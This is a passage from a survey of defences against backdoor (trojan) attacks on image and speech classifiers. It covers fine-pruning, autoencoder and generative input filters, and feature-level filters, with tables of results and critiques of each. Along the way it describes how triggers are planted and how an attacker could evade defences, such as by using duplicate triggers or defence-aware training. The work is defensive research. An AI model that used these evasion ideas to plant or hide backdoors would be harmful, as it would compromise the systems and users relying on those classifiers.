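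| Speech, fine-tuning | 99.0% | 43.5% | 98.8% | 52.0% |
| Speech, fine-pruning | 98.8% | 2.0% | 98.6% | 0.0% |
| Traffic signs, no defence | 84.9% | 99.1% | 82.0% | 89.9% |
| Traffic signs, fine-tuning | 85.7% | 92.1% | 87.2% | 41.9% |
| Traffic signs, fine-pruning | 87.3% | 28.8% | 87.4% | 36.6% |

Fine-pruning did at least as well as fine-tuning against both attackers on every model, and it lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.2 points. It was also quick, since fine-tuning the networks took only a few minutes on powerful processors.

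The traffic-sign attacker has no single target class, so the paper defines attack success for traffic signs as the proportion of the detector's accuracy that the trigger destroys. After fine-pruning against the ordinary attacker, attack success was 28.8% and clean accuracy was 87.3%. The recovery accuracy, meaning the share of triggered signs still classified correctly, was therefore 0.873 × (1 − 0.288), or about 62%. By the same calculation, it was under 1% without a defence and about 7% after plain fine-tuning. A defence can't be expected to reduce attack success to zero, because a sticky note also confuses an untrojaned detector. When Gu and colleagues tested one, its accuracy fell from 90% to 82% on signs with a yellow square, which would count as an attack success of about 9%. The paper reports no recovery accuracy for faces or speech.

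The table only partly supports the silent-neuron explanation. The traffic-sign results fit it well, since fine-tuning hardly affected the ordinary trojan but more than halved the success rate of the one that shared its neurons with normal behaviour. The speech results do not fit, because fine-tuning left the neuron-sharing trojan with a higher success rate than the ordinary one. The face results do not fit either, because plain fine-tuning removed the trojan completely even though the face recogniser had trigger neurons that were dormant on clean images. Changes in earlier layers could explain this, but the paper doesn't investigate that possibility.

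Veldanda and Garg (2020), in *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses*, later questioned the premise that a trojan occupies separate neurons. They trained a face recogniser with the same sunglasses trigger as the 2018 paper but different settings, such as the learning rate and batch size, and the trojan's neurons also responded to clean faces. Fine-pruning reduced attack success only from 99.98% to 95.97%. Nobody had designed this network to resist pruning, so a trojan can end up in shared neurons by accident, and fine-tuning doesn't necessarily remove it.

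Pruning a network before fine-tuning it weakens trojans more on average, but not in every case. In 2023 tests of ten attacks on CIFAR-10, using 5% of the clean data, Zhu and colleagues measured an average attack success rate of 38.8% after plain fine-tuning and 21.7% after fine-pruning, which prunes first. For the blended trojan that had resisted fine-tuning, pruning first cut the rate from 82.2% to 8.3%. But for an attack that poisons images without changing their labels, the rate was 78.7% with pruning first, compared with 10.8% for fine-tuning alone.

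Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg do not guarantee that fine-tuning will remove a trojan. Fine-tuning starts from weights the vendor chose, and a malicious vendor could look for weights that contain the trojan but are close to a good solution for clean data. They suggest adding random noise to the weights before fine-tuning. Enough noise would erase any trojan, because it amounts to starting again from random weights, but it would also erase the training the buyer paid for. They do not say how much noise would be enough.

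## How are autoencoder filters trained to handle harder triggers?

A buyer who can't change the classifier's weights has to rely on an input filter, and the 2017 filter is weak against triggers that look natural. In 2022, Do and colleagues kept the autoencoder but changed its training loss. They designed three new losses and tested them against the same five attacks, so the results show what each added term contributes.

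### Adding the classifier's mistakes to the loss

Let x be a clean image, F the filter and x° = F(x) the rebuilt image. The 2017 filter minimises only the pixel error between x° and x. The first new version, Input Filtering (IF), also counts the suspect classifier's mistakes on the rebuilt image:

L_IF = −log p(y | x°) + λ₁‖x° − x‖

Here y is the true label of x, p(y | x°) is the probability the classifier assigns to y given the input x°, and λ₁ sets the weight of the pixel error.

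Suppose one filter copies a handwritten 3 with a pixel error of 0.5, mostly in the background, and the classifier gives the label 3 a probability of 0.95. Another filter has a pixel error of 0.4, but it blurs the stroke, and the probability falls to 0.2. The 2017 loss is lower for the second filter. With λ₁ = 1, the IF loss is 0.05 + 0.5 = 0.55 for the first filter and 1.61 + 0.4 = 2.01 for the second, so training with the IF loss favors the filter that preserves the stroke.

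With the new term, the buyer can no longer treat the classifier as a black box, as the 2017 filter allowed. Training now needs a label for every image, and the usual method also needs gradients passed back through the classifier. The buyer must train a new filter for each classifier.

Do and colleagues compared the 2017 loss with IF on four datasets. Earlier experiments had also used two of these, MNIST and CIFAR-10. GTSRB contains German traffic signs in 43 classes, and CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, which they sorted into eight classes by three features (heavy makeup, a smile, a slightly open mouth). They trained each filter on 70% of the dataset's test images (7,000 for CIFAR-10) and tested it on the remaining 30%.

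Two of the five attacks were WaNet's warping and the Input-Aware attack. The other three were harder versions of older triggers. The first of these used 20 small random patches, each with its own place in the picture, and any one of them activated the trojan. The second blended one of several faint noise patterns over the whole picture, and the third blended in one of five colourful pictures. The table gives the attack success rate with each filter in place.

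| Trigger | CIFAR-10, 2017 filter | CIFAR-10, IF | GTSRB, 2017 filter | GTSRB, IF | CelebA, 2017 filter | CelebA, IF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random patches | 2.74% | 2.30% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 9.98% | 8.62% |
| Blended noise | 0.78% | 1.01% | 0.00% | 0.03% | 25.57% | 13.83% |
| Blended pictures | 35.85% | 37.48% | 52.61% | 52.27% | 73.63% | 59.39% |
| Input-Aware | 20.48% | 16.35% | 2.06% | 0.66% | 15.09% | 11.95% |
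| Warping (WaNet) | 34.85% | 4.82% | 62.33% | 9.83% | 76.49% | 15.21% |

The classifier term made by far the most difference against warping. It made little difference against blended pictures on two of the three datasets, and more than a third of those attacks still succeeded on each dataset.

On MNIST the two filters performed similarly, and neither let more than 3.7% of attacks through. These results also show whether a filter can remove a mark and leave the digit readable, which the 2017 experiment with printed 4s could not show. With the 2017 loss, the classifiers correctly labeled about 88% to 98% of triggered digits, depending on the attack.

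The classifier term may help so much against warping because it trains the filter not to set off the trojan by itself. An autoencoder smooths and slightly displaces edges, as a warp does, so the 2017 filter may have turned some clean signs into triggered ones. It lowered clean accuracy by 10.7 points in front of the traffic-sign classifier with the warping trojan, but by less than half a point in front of the four traffic-sign classifiers with other trojans. The IF loss counts every accidental trigger as a mistake, which training then corrects, and IF lost only 0.08 points on the classifier with the warping trojan. No such gap appeared on CIFAR-10 or CelebA, so accidental triggering can't be the whole explanation.

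### Charging for information

Variational Input Filtering (VIF) adds a charge for each piece of information that the filter passes on. It uses a variational autoencoder, whose first half does not output a fixed code. For each number in the code, it outputs a mean μ and a spread σ, and the second half receives a random draw from the bell curve that these two define. The loss becomes

L_VIF = L_IF + λ₂D_KL

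where D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the bell curves are from a standard one with mean 0 and spread 1. For a single number in the code it equals

½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

If μ is 0 and σ is 1 for every picture, the KL penalty is zero, but the decoder receives pure noise. To pass on any information about the picture, the encoder has to vary μ from picture to picture and keep σ small enough that the noise doesn't hide the differences. With μ = 2 and σ = 0.1, the penalty is ½(4 + 0.01 − 1 + 4.61), or about 3.8.

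Averaged over all pictures, the penalty equals the information that the code carries about the picture plus a quantity that is never negative. A low average penalty therefore guarantees that little information gets through to the decoder, which works only from the code. A detail survives only if keeping it reduces the pixel error or the classifier's error by more than it raises the penalty. Faint texture usually doesn't reduce either error enough to survive, so a faint blended trigger, which is mostly texture, is usually lost.

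Do and colleagues found that clean accuracy and attack success both stayed high when λ₂ was very small. They chose 0.003 because it gave the best recovery accuracy. A buyer can't measure recovery accuracy without the trigger, so they can't check this choice directly, but they could reasonably copy the value because it worked best on several datasets.

They also ran VIF with four network designs on CIFAR-10, including the two extremes mentioned earlier. The ranges cover all five attacks.

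| Filter design | Numbers in the middle layer | Clean accuracy lost | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (simplest) | 256 | 32.7 to 40.9 points | 3.5% to 14.5% |
| B | 2,048 | 8.7 to 10.5 points | 2.0% to 10.6% |
| C | 8,192 | 6.4 to 8.0 points | 1.2% to 10.5% |
| D (with skip connections) | 8,192, plus connections around it | Less than 0.3 points | 98.9% to 100% |

The middle-layer sizes are those of the plain autoencoders from which the VIF versions derive. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so design C's middle layer is wider than the image. A filter can evidently work without a narrow middle layer if something else limits what it passes on.

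A better filter design can improve both clean accuracy and resistance to attacks, despite the trade-off between them. Design C kept more clean accuracy than B against every attack and stopped more triggers in four of the five cases. In design D, the skip connections bypass the penalty on information. This penalty stayed close to zero throughout training, and changing λ₂ had no effect on the attacks. Do and colleagues suggest penalizing the information in the skip connections as well, but leave this for future work.

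### Training against invented triggers

A filter that trains only on clean images never gets any practice in removing a trigger. Adversarial Input Filtering (AIF) supplies the practice with a second network, the generator, which invents triggers during training. The two networks train in turns:

1. The generator receives a random class k and outputs a mask and a pattern. The blending formula applies them to a clean image x and gives a triggered image x̃.
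2. The generator's weights change so that the classifier answers k more often, both for x̃ and for its filtered version x̃°. A penalty discourages large masks.
3. The filter's weights change so that x̃° looks like the clean image x and the classifier gives it the true label y.

The filter's loss is

L_AIF = L_IF − λ₄ log p(y | x̃°) + λ₅‖x̃° − x‖

The last term compares the filtered image with x, the image before the trigger was added. Reproducing the trigger therefore increases the loss, whereas it would reduce the loss in ordinary autoencoder training.

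The generator's triggers need not look like the attacker's. Do and colleagues tried four ways of recovering the real triggers of an Input-Aware trojan by searching for patterns that fool the classifier, and none worked. They still expected training on the generated triggers to improve the filter. In early runs, the generator beat the filter by making its triggers ever larger, and the triggered images became so unlike the originals that the filter learned little from them. The researchers therefore capped the size of the mask.

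### What the added terms achieve

On CIFAR-10, the next table compares the three filters against Neural Attention Distillation (NAD), a form of fine-tuning that uses a fine-tuned copy of the classifier as a teacher. Each cell gives the attack success rate, then the recovery accuracy. The recovery accuracies are calculated from the losses Do and colleagues report.

| Trigger | IF | VIF | AIF | NAD |
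|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random patches | 2.3%, 87% | 2.5%, 84% | 2.4%, 86% | 35.7%, 53% |
| Blended noise | 1.0%, 90% | 1.2%, 87% | 1.1%, 89% | 1.8%, 66% |
| Blended pictures | 37.5%, 61% | 10.5%, 79% | 2.0%, 88% | 1.6%, 76% |
| Input-Aware | 16.4%, 76% | 3.1%, 82% | 5.3%, 83% | 1.8%, 90% |
| Warping (WaNet) | 4.8%, 87% | 4.0%, 84% | 1.2%, 89% | 0.9%, 89% |
| Clean accuracy lost | 3.2 to 4.8 points | 6.4 to 8.0 points | 4.3 to 5.6 points | 2.5 to 3.9 points |

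AIF is the best of the filters. It removes the blended pictures that got past IF, and it lowers clean accuracy less than VIF does, because VIF also discards harmless detail. VIF is easier to train, since it needs no second network. All the methods also lowered the accuracy of a matching classifier that was never poisoned by about as much as that of the trojaned classifiers (7.8 points for VIF and 4.7 for AIF), so the loss comes mainly from the defences rather than the trojans.

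Against blended noise, NAD reduced attack success to 1.8%, almost as low as the filters did, but a third of the triggered pictures were still misclassified. NAD may have been at a disadvantage because Do and colleagues lowered its starting learning rate from 0.1 to 0.0001, and low learning rates tend to leave trojans in place. They lowered it because the higher rate badly damaged clean accuracy in their experiments.

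The order changes from one dataset to another. On the traffic signs, NAD left no attack with a success rate above 0.05% and slightly improved clean accuracy, while the best filter still let through 7.5% of the blended pictures. On MNIST, NAD left 85% and 88% attack success for the two kinds of blended trigger, and VIF and AIF left less than 4% for every trigger. (Februus, which cuts suspicious regions out of the picture and fills them in again, did worse than the filters in nearly all these tests.)

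On CelebA, the attack success rates under VIF and AIF are between 8% and 18%. It is hard to say how much of this is due to trojans, because the classifiers were only about 79% accurate to begin with and Do and colleagues don't report an attack success rate for a matching classifier that was never poisoned.

The filters had a more serious weakness against all-to-all attacks on MNIST, the simplest dataset. When the trigger made the classifier label each digit as the next one, VIF let through 50% of the attacks with random patches and 64% of the Input-Aware attacks, while AIF let through 19% and 24%. On CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, neither filter let through more than 7% of the all-to-all attacks. Do and colleagues don't explain why the results on MNIST were worse. A buyer would have had no warning, because the filters changed clean accuracy on MNIST by less than half a percentage point.

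### Comparing the answers with and without the filter

These filters rewrite every picture, which lowers accuracy on clean pictures even when there is no attack. To avoid this, Do and colleagues propose filtering-then-contrasting, in which the classifier labels each picture before and after filtering. The system returns the label if the two match, and otherwise flags the picture as triggered and discards it.

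The method misses any trigger that survives the filter, because the classifier then assigns the target class to both the original and the filtered picture, so the labels agree. On CIFAR-10 with VIF, the comparison missed between 1.3% and 10.9% of triggered pictures, nearly the same as the attack success rates with VIF alone.

False alarms are more common than the loss of clean accuracy suggests. If, among 100 clean pictures, the filter turns eight right answers into wrong ones, corrects two wrong answers, and changes one wrong answer into a different wrong answer, clean accuracy falls by six points, but the system discards all eleven pictures because their labels changed. On CIFAR-10, VIF raised false alarms for about 11% of clean pictures and AIF for 8% to 9%. On CelebA, where the classifier often has low confidence, the rates for the two filters ranged from 16% to 21%. On MNIST and GTSRB,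 they stayed below 1.4%.

Do and colleagues argue that false alarms reduce only the number of pictures the system can process, not its accuracy. This argument is fair where someone can take another photograph or look at the picture. It is weaker for a car that discards one in ten photographs of the signs ahead, because the car still has to decide what to do.

*Defending Deep Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attack by Using De-Trigger Autoencoder* (Kwon, 2025) uses the same kind of comparison. The autoencoder removes the trigger, and the method flags the input as triggered if the classifier's answer changes. This caught 91.5% of triggered inputs on MNIST, 82.3% on Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothes) and 90.9% on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on legitimate inputs was 96.1%, 89.6% and 91.2%, respectively. On MNIST, Kwon's method missed 8.5% of triggered digits, while the VIF comparison missed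 at most 2.8% in attacks with one target class. These results come from separate experiments, so they can't be used to rank the two methods.

Comparison is most useful when the trigger is large. Do and colleagues enlarged the random patches on CIFAR-10 from 5×5 pixels to 23×23, enough to cover more than half of the image.

| Side of patch | Share of picture covered | Attack success, IF | Attack success, AIF | Attack success, VIF | Recovery accuracy lost, VIF | Missed triggers, VIF with comparison | False alarms, VIF with comparison |
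|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 pixels | 2% | 2.3% | 2.4% | 2.5% | 11 points | 2.6% | 11.0% |
| 11 pixels | 12% | 6.3% | 3.3% | 3.9% | 31 points | 3.9% | 14.4% |
| 17 pixels | 28% | 22.5% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 56 points | 4.9% | 12.8% |
| 23 pixels | 52% | 64.4% | 28.1% | 7.2% | 78 points | 6.8% | 14.1% |

VIF still stops the attacks, but it can't restore what the patch has covered. With the largest patch, the classifier gives the true label to only about one triggered picture in six, so discarding such a picture is better than guessing its label. Strong blended noise has the same effect. When noise made up 70% of each picture, VIF held attack success to 0.2%, but recovery accuracy was 81 points below normal clean accuracy. The comparison missed only 0.3% of the triggered pictures.

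AIF is less effective than VIF against large patches. Removing the cap on the generator's mask didn't help, even though the cap limits the filter's training to small triggers. Attacks with the largest patches still succeeded 30% of the time.

### Changing what the classifier's labels mean

An ordinary filter has to turn a picture of a cat into something that the classifier still calls a cat. Chen, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *REFINE*, see this requirement as the source of the trade-off, because a filter that must preserve the cat can't change the picture very much. Their method removes the requirement by shuffling the labels:

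1. The buyer chooses a fixed reordering of the classes in which no class keeps its own place. For example, the answer "ship" now stands for "cat".
2. An autoencoder trains to turn pictures of cats into images that the suspect classifier calls ships, and likewise for the other classes.
3. In use, each picture goes through the autoencoder and the classifier, and the reordering translates the answer "ship" back into "cat".

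The rewritten image no longer has to resemble the original, so the autoencoder can change any part of it, including a trigger. The buyer doesn't need labelled images, because the suspect classifier can label the clean training images. This is safe because nothing in them activates the trojan. A second loss term, the supervised contrastive loss, makes rewritten images of the same class similar to one another and different from those of other classes. Training the standard version still requires gradients through the classifier.

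A theorem supports the argument for larger changes. If C(x) stands for the classifier's output probabilities for a triggered picture x, and x′ is the rewritten picture, then

average ‖C(x) − C(x′)‖ ≤ 2α√K · W₁

K is the number of classes, and α depends on how the rewriting distributes the pictures. W₁ is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the classifier's internal features move, as a whole, when the filter rewrites the pictures. A filter that leaves these features almost unchanged can't change the classifier's answers much, so it can't stop an attack. The theorem doesn't guarantee that large changes in the features will stop the attack.

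Chen and colleagues tested the method against seven attacks on CIFAR-10 and on a 50-class subset of ImageNet. Attack success fell from at least 81% to between 0% and 2.7%. Clean accuracy dropped by 0.8 to 3.0 points on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, it rose slightly for three of the trojaned classifiers and fell by up to 4.5 points for the other four.

The autoencoder in these experiments was a U-Net, which has skip connections like those that made VIF useless in design D. Without the reordering, the U-Net failed in much the same way, and six of the seven attacks on CIFAR-10 still succeeded between 63% and 99.5% of the time. With the reordering, no attack succeeded more than 2% of the time.

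Part of that improvement may come from the way attack success is counted. Suppose the attacker's target class is "ship" and the trojan still works on every triggered picture. The classifier outputs "ship", the reordering changes this to "cat", and the measured attack success is 0%, although every triggered picture that doesn't show a cat has the wrong label. The attacker would only have lost control over which wrong label appears. Recovery accuracy would show whether the autoencoder removes the triggers, but the main experiments report only clean accuracy and attack success.

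The same doubt applies to Chen and colleagues' test of an attacker who knows about the defence. In that test, the attacker trained the trojaned classifier together with an imitation of the defence. The attack success rate stayed at about 1%, which they attribute to the buyer's freedom to choose another reordering and train another autoencoder.

### A filter inside the classifier

A filter can also sit between two of the classifier's layers, where it changes features instead of pixels. *Neural Polarizer* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) inserts a single linear layer near the end of the network and freezes all the vendor's weights. At each position in the picture, the new layer outputs weighted mixtures of the incoming features. It initially copies its input exactly, and training then adjusts the mixtures. The buyer needs labelled clean pictures and enough access to the classifier to insert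 a layer.

Training on clean pictures alone would never correct the new layer's weights on silent neurons, so Zhu and colleagues create stand-ins for triggered pictures. For each clean picture, they find the wrong class to which the network currently assigns the highest probability, then compute a small change to the pixels that pushes the output towards that class. They train the layer so that the network classifies both the altered and unaltered pictures correctly, and recompute the changes after each update. This is similar to AIF's invented triggers, except that the method calculates a new change for each picture instead of training a generator.

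An experiment on CIFAR-10 confirms that the stand-ins are necessary to defend against some trojans. When the extra layer was trained on clean pictures alone, a simple patch trigger worked only 1.2% of the time, but a blended trigger still worked 99.6% of the time. The full training reduced the blended trigger's success rate to 0.4%.

In the main tests, the buyer had 5% of the clean training data. On CIFAR-10, the average success rate of eight attacks fell from 95.2% to 1.6%, and clean accuracy fell from 93.0% to 90.8%. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder set of photographs, average attack success fell from 89.9% to 2.2%, but clean accuracy fell further than on CIFAR-10, from 56.5% to 50.5%. Training took less than a minute for CIFAR-10 because it updated only one layer.

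Zhu and colleagues also tested an attacker with some knowledge of the defence. This attacker trained the trojaned classifiers to resist small harmful changes to the pixels, so that those changes would be worse substitutes for the trigger. The layer still limited attack success to 3.9–5.2% for the four trojans they tried.

### Learning from suspicious recordings

The filters above start from clean data because a buyer rarely has a sample of the trigger. But once the classifier is in use, an attacker has to reveal the trigger to exploit it. *SpeechGuard* (Xin and Lv, 2026), the manuscript of a 2024 conference paper, uses this exposure to protect classifiers that recognise spoken words.

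The system first flags suspicious recordings by mixing each incoming recording with 100 others and checking how much the classifier's outputs vary. Mixing usually changes the output for ordinary speech, but a trigger tends to force the same output every time, so low variation suggests a trigger. The system then trains an autoencoder on 100 of the flagged recordings.

This autoencoder works on a spectrogram, a grid that shows a recording's energy in each short moment and narrow band of pitch. It estimates whether to keep or silence the sound in each cell, rather than trying to reproduce its input. The correct answer is to keep the cells where the speech is louder than the trigger and silence the rest. The method suits triggers that occupy moments or pitches with little speech.

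Working out the correct answers for training requires a clean recording to match each flagged one, typically one with the same label. The classifier can't supply this label, because the attacker chooses its answer for triggered recordings. Someone would probably have to listen to the flagged recordings to identify the word in each.

Xin and Lv tested three kinds of trigger on two speech datasets with two network designs. Before cleaning, the triggers worked at least 98% of the time. Afterwards, between 0.4% and 9.4% of them did. How many words the classifier then recognised depended on the trigger:

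| Trigger | Recovery accuracy after cleaning | Accuracy lost on clean recordings that go through the autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 61% to 87% | 14 to 36 points |
| Background sound, such as a whistle | 86% to 93% | 6 to 11 points |
| High-pitched pulse | 91% to 95% | 1 to 9 points |

Random noise spreads over the whole spectrogram, so the autoencoder can't silence it without also silencing speech. The losses on clean recordings matter less than they would for an ordinary filter, because the autoencoder processes only the recordings that the first stage flags. If the first stage wrongly flags 5% of clean recordings and accuracy on those drops by 36 points, overall clean accuracy falls by 1.8 points.

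The attack success figures cover only the recordings that reach the autoencoder. In one case with background sounds, the first stage missed 6.5% of triggered recordings while wrongly flagging 5% of clean ones, and 1.5% of the attacks still worked after cleaning. If every missed trigger works, the overall attack success rate is 0.065 + 0.935 × 0.015, or about 8%.

Training a filter this way gives it much more information about the attack than training it on clean data, but the filter isn't ready when the classifier goes into service. The system can only reject suspicious recordings until it has collected enough of them to train on, and an attacker with a single important use for the trigger may never supply a hundred examples.

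## Can pretrained generative models do the filtering instead?

The filters described so far learn what ordinary inputs look like from examples that the defender has collected. A buyer with few clean pictures, or none, can instead use a pretrained generative model, a network that creates new images or fills in missing parts of existing ones. Many such models have been trained on large public collections of pictures, and their weights have been released. These models are trained independently of the vendor, so when one redraws the area where a trigger was, it usually draws something ordinary. Most of the methods below also treat the classifier as a black box and use only the labels it returns.

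### Repainting the region behind the answer

The oldest of these methods still needs some clean pictures. Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe (2019), in *Februus*, reasoned that a trigger must dominate the classifier's decision and therefore gives away its own position. Their method has three steps:

1. GradCAM, a standard tool for explaining a classifier's answers, computes a heat map of the regions that raised the score of the predicted class.
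2. Februus cuts out the regions where the heat exceeds a threshold and puts a box of neutral colour in their place.
3. A generative network repaints the box, and the classifier labels the result.

GradCAM works with the feature maps of a late convolutional layer. A feature map is the grid of outputs that one channel gives for the different places in the picture. If aᵢ is the map of channel i, the heat map is

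heat = ReLU(Σ wᵢaᵢ)

where wᵢ is the average rate at which the predicted class's score rises with the outputs of channel i.

Suppose a picture of a stop sign has a trigger sticker in one corner, and the maps are two-by-two grids. One channel responds to the sign and outputs 1 in the three cells without the sticker. Another responds to the sticker and outputs 2 in the fourth cell. If their weights for the answer "speed limit" are −1 and 5, the weighted sum is −1 in three cells and 10 in the fourth. ReLU turns the negative values into 0, so the heat map marks only the sticker, which Februus then removes.

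Without the sticker, the first channel outputs 1 in all four cells and the classifier predicts "stop sign". If the channel's weight for that class is 3, the heat is 3 everywhere, and Februus cuts out the sign. The repainting network then has to recreate the sign so that the classifier can recognize it.

Doan and colleagues train this network on clean, unlabelled pictures with random holes. It learns to fill the holes while two other networks are trained to distinguish its output from real pictures, one using the whole picture and the other using the filled part. They report that Februus reduced attack success from 100% to nearly 0% on four datasets without lowering accuracy on clean pictures, and that it handled triggers covering up to a quarter of the picture. Leaving the boxes unpainted lowered the classifier's performance by up to 10%. The buyer needs read access to the classifier's weights,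 because GradCAM uses gradients.

Do and colleagues got much worse results. On CIFAR-10, Februus reduced the success rate of random-patch attacks to 12.6%, but 92.7% of attacks with blended pictures and 98.7% of those with warping still worked. Clean accuracy fell by 27 to 56 points. However, they did not test the complete method, because the published code had no script for training the repainting network. They replaced the network with a simple routine from the image-processing library OpenCV, which fills a hole from the pixels around it. They also chose the threshold and the GradCAM layer that worked best against patches and kept them for every other attack.

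The substitute routine probably explains part of the lost clean accuracy, since it can't redraw a missing animal. It is less likely to explain the surviving attacks, because even a perfect repainter would leave in place any trigger the heat map failed to mark. Do and colleagues point out that GradCAM suits compact patches, not noise or distortion spread over the whole picture. Another of their results fits the stop-sign example. With Februus in place, the classifier correctly labeled about 75% of CIFAR-10 pictures with a patch, but only 46% of clean ones. The subject is the hottest region in a clean picture, but a patch draws the heat away from it.

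### Hiding patches at random

A masked autoencoder is trained to rebuild a whole picture from a small visible part of it. Sun, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Mask and Restore*, use a public one to find triggers as well as to remove them. Their method, BDMAE, needs no clean pictures and no access to the classifier beyond its labels. It divides each picture into a grid of 14 by 14 patches and proceeds as follows:

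1. Hide a random 75% of the patches, let the masked autoencoder fill them in, and record the classifier's label for the result. The standard settings repeat this 25 times.
2. Give each patch an image score, which is high if the restored version looks unlike the original, and a label score, which is high if hiding the patch often went together with a change of label.
3. Hide high-scoring patches and their neighbours together, because triggers usually form one connected shape, and use the results to sharpen the scores.
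4. Restore the most suspicious patches at several thresholds, combine the restorations into one picture, and classify it.

The third step is necessary because random hiding gives only a weak signal. A patch's label score is the share of all trials in which the patch was hidden and the label changed. Suppose the trigger fills one of the 196 patches and the label changes exactly when that patch is hidden. The trigger's patch then scores 0.75 on average, while any other patch scores 0.75 × 146/195, or about 0.56, because each trial hides most patches. If the trigger fills four patches and any one of them is enough to activate the trojan, the averages drop to about 0.31 and 0.23. The label score therefore works best for small triggers. The image score helps with large or complex triggers, because they look very different from what the autoencoder generates in their place.

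On 500 CIFAR-10 pictures, BDMAE reduced attack success from 99.0% to less than 1%. DiffPure, which regenerates the entire picture, reduced it to about 16%. Sun and colleagues limited BDMAE to triggers that occupy a small area. This limit matters because when a faint cartoon covers the whole picture, every group of visible patches contains some of it, so the autoencoder may rebuild the cartoon along with everything else.

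### Damaging the whole picture and restoring it

A filter that treats every part of the picture alike doesn't have to find the trigger. The usual tool for this kind of filtering is a diffusion model, which learns to remove random noise from pictures in many small steps. It can generate a new picture from pure noise or fill in plausible detail where a damaged picture has lost it.

ZIP (2023) damages the picture with a simple transformation, such as blurring it or removing its colour, then restores it with a pretrained diffusion model. Like the earlier three-pixel filter, a blur averages neighbouring pixels, so it removes a trigger that makes neighbouring pixels differ but not one that brightens them all equally. It also destroys harmless detail such as a cat's whisker, and the diffusion model then has to infer that the whisker was there.

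SampDetox (2024) adds light noise to the whole picture and removes it with a diffusion model, which is meant to erase faint triggers. It then compares the result with the original. Where the two differ strongly, it suspects a visible trigger, adds much heavier noise and denoises again. In the recommended settings, the light noise corresponds to 20 steps of the diffusion process and the heavy noise to 120.

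DataElixir (2024) puts a detector in front of the diffusion model and purifies only the pictures that the detector flags. Most clean pictures pass through unchanged, which protects clean accuracy, but any triggered picture that the detector misses also passes through unchanged.

### Removing one object at a time

TRIM, which Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) present in *Beyond Small Patches*, returned in September 2026 to the search for a suspicious region. It uses objects and parts of objects instead of a fixed grid:

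1. A pretrained segmentation model divides the picture into regions, such as a mouse, a sheet of paper or a yellow square. TRIM leaves out any region that covers more than a quarter of the picture, because it is probably the subject or the background.
2. An inpainting model paints over one region at a time, and the classifier labels each version.
3. If the label changes, TRIM marks the region as suspicious. It then repaints all the marked regions of the original picture together and takes the classifier's label for the result.

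TRIM also stores a numerical description of each region it has tested. When a very similar region appears in a later picture, TRIM reuses the earlier result.

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy compared TRIM with ZIP, ShrinkPad (which shrinks the picture and pads the edges), and FLARE (which was designed for cleaning training data). The table averages results over five attacks on CIFAR-10 and four on ImageNet-10, a set of larger photographs in ten classes. It omits a fifth attack on ImageNet-10 that succeeded only 10% of the time without any defence.

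| Defence | CIFAR-10, clean accuracy | CIFAR-10, attack success | ImageNet-10, clean accuracy | ImageNet-10, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 97.9% | 80.8% | 95.5% |
| ShrinkPad | 73.3% | 8.8% | 63.0% | 45.5% |
| ZIP | 80.2% | 35.2% | 61.5% | 50.7% |
| FLARE | 70.4% | 18.6% | 54.7% | 13.9% |
| TRIM | 85.8% | 3.8% | 76.4% | 4.8% |

TRIM did best on both measures, but only the ImageNet-10 results involve a generative model, because on small pictures TRIM paints over regions with an OpenCV routine. The triggers in this comparison measured three by three pixels. At that size, the "blended" attack is presumably a faint patch, so its low success rate (about 6% on each dataset) doesn't show that TRIM can remove a pattern spread over the whole picture. TRIM's limit on region size would prevent it from repainting such a pattern in one piece.

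TRIM was less effective against triggers that differ from picture to picture. On CIFAR-10, the Input-Aware attack still worked 16.3% of the time, partly because its patterns rarely resemble anything in TRIM's memory. Two triggers in one picture can also defeat the test in principle. If each is enough to activate the trojan, painting over either one leaves the label unchanged, and TRIM marks neither. An attacker who knows about TRIM could exploit this by putting the same sticker on a sign twice. In an experiment with two triggers, only 3.5% of attacks succeeded, but Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy warn against treating this as a guarantee.

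TRIM's settings matter a great deal. In a test with a larger patch on ImageNet-10, the classifier's clean accuracy was 79.1% without a defence and 78.5% when TRIM could repaint only the most suspicious regions. At a looser setting, it was 38.2% because TRIM painted over parts of the subject. A buyer with some labelled clean pictures would notice such a loss and could correct it.

### Restoring the picture from a description

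A diffusion model given only a blurred picture has to infer what the blur removed. *SemPurify* (Yu, Meerza and colleagues, October 2026) also gives the model two descriptions of the original. Before the picture is blurred, a public image-tagging model produces a list of words and a more detailed numerical description. A text-to-image diffusion model then restores the picture, using the blurred version for the layout and both descriptions for the content.

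This helps only if the trigger doesn't affect the descriptions. In one example, a trigger made the classifier call a church a dog. The tagging model still listed a church, a clock, a tower and the sky, but no dog, because nobody had trained it to associate the trigger with dogs. The buyer must therefore be able to trust the tagging model. The attacker can download the same public models and look for a trigger that gets through them.

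Yu and colleagues tested six filters against five attacks: two kinds of patch, blended noise, a blended cartoon and WaNet's warping. The filters used no clean pictures from the datasets under test. Each cell in the table gives average clean accuracy, attack success and recovery accuracy, in that order. The times are for Imagenette pictures on a data-centre graphics processor. Imagenette is the photograph set that Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy call ImageNet-10.

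| Defence | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | Imagenette | Seconds per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89%, 99.9%, 10% | 98%, 99.8%, 6% | 86%, 89.9%, 19% | – |
| ShrinkPad | 65%, 21.9%, 43% | 51%, 8.5%, 45% | 78%, 20.3%, 59% | 0.005 |
| BDMAE | 88%, 40.3%, 46% | 97%, 26.2%, 66% | 81%, 35.7%, 45% | 0.21 |
| ZIP | 76%, 2.7%, 72% | 81%, 6.8%, 75% | 81%, 6.6%, 79% | 1.04 |
| DataElixir | 89%, 1.3%, 69% | 95%, 13.6%, 34% | 86%, 34.4%, 56% | 15.3 |
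| SampDetox | 78%, 0.9%, 74% | 52%, 5.3%, 47% | 86%, 29.4%, 59% | 12.2 |
| SemPurify | 86%, 1.2%, 85% | 91%, 2.4%, 86% | 84%, 3.2%, 83% | 0.51 |

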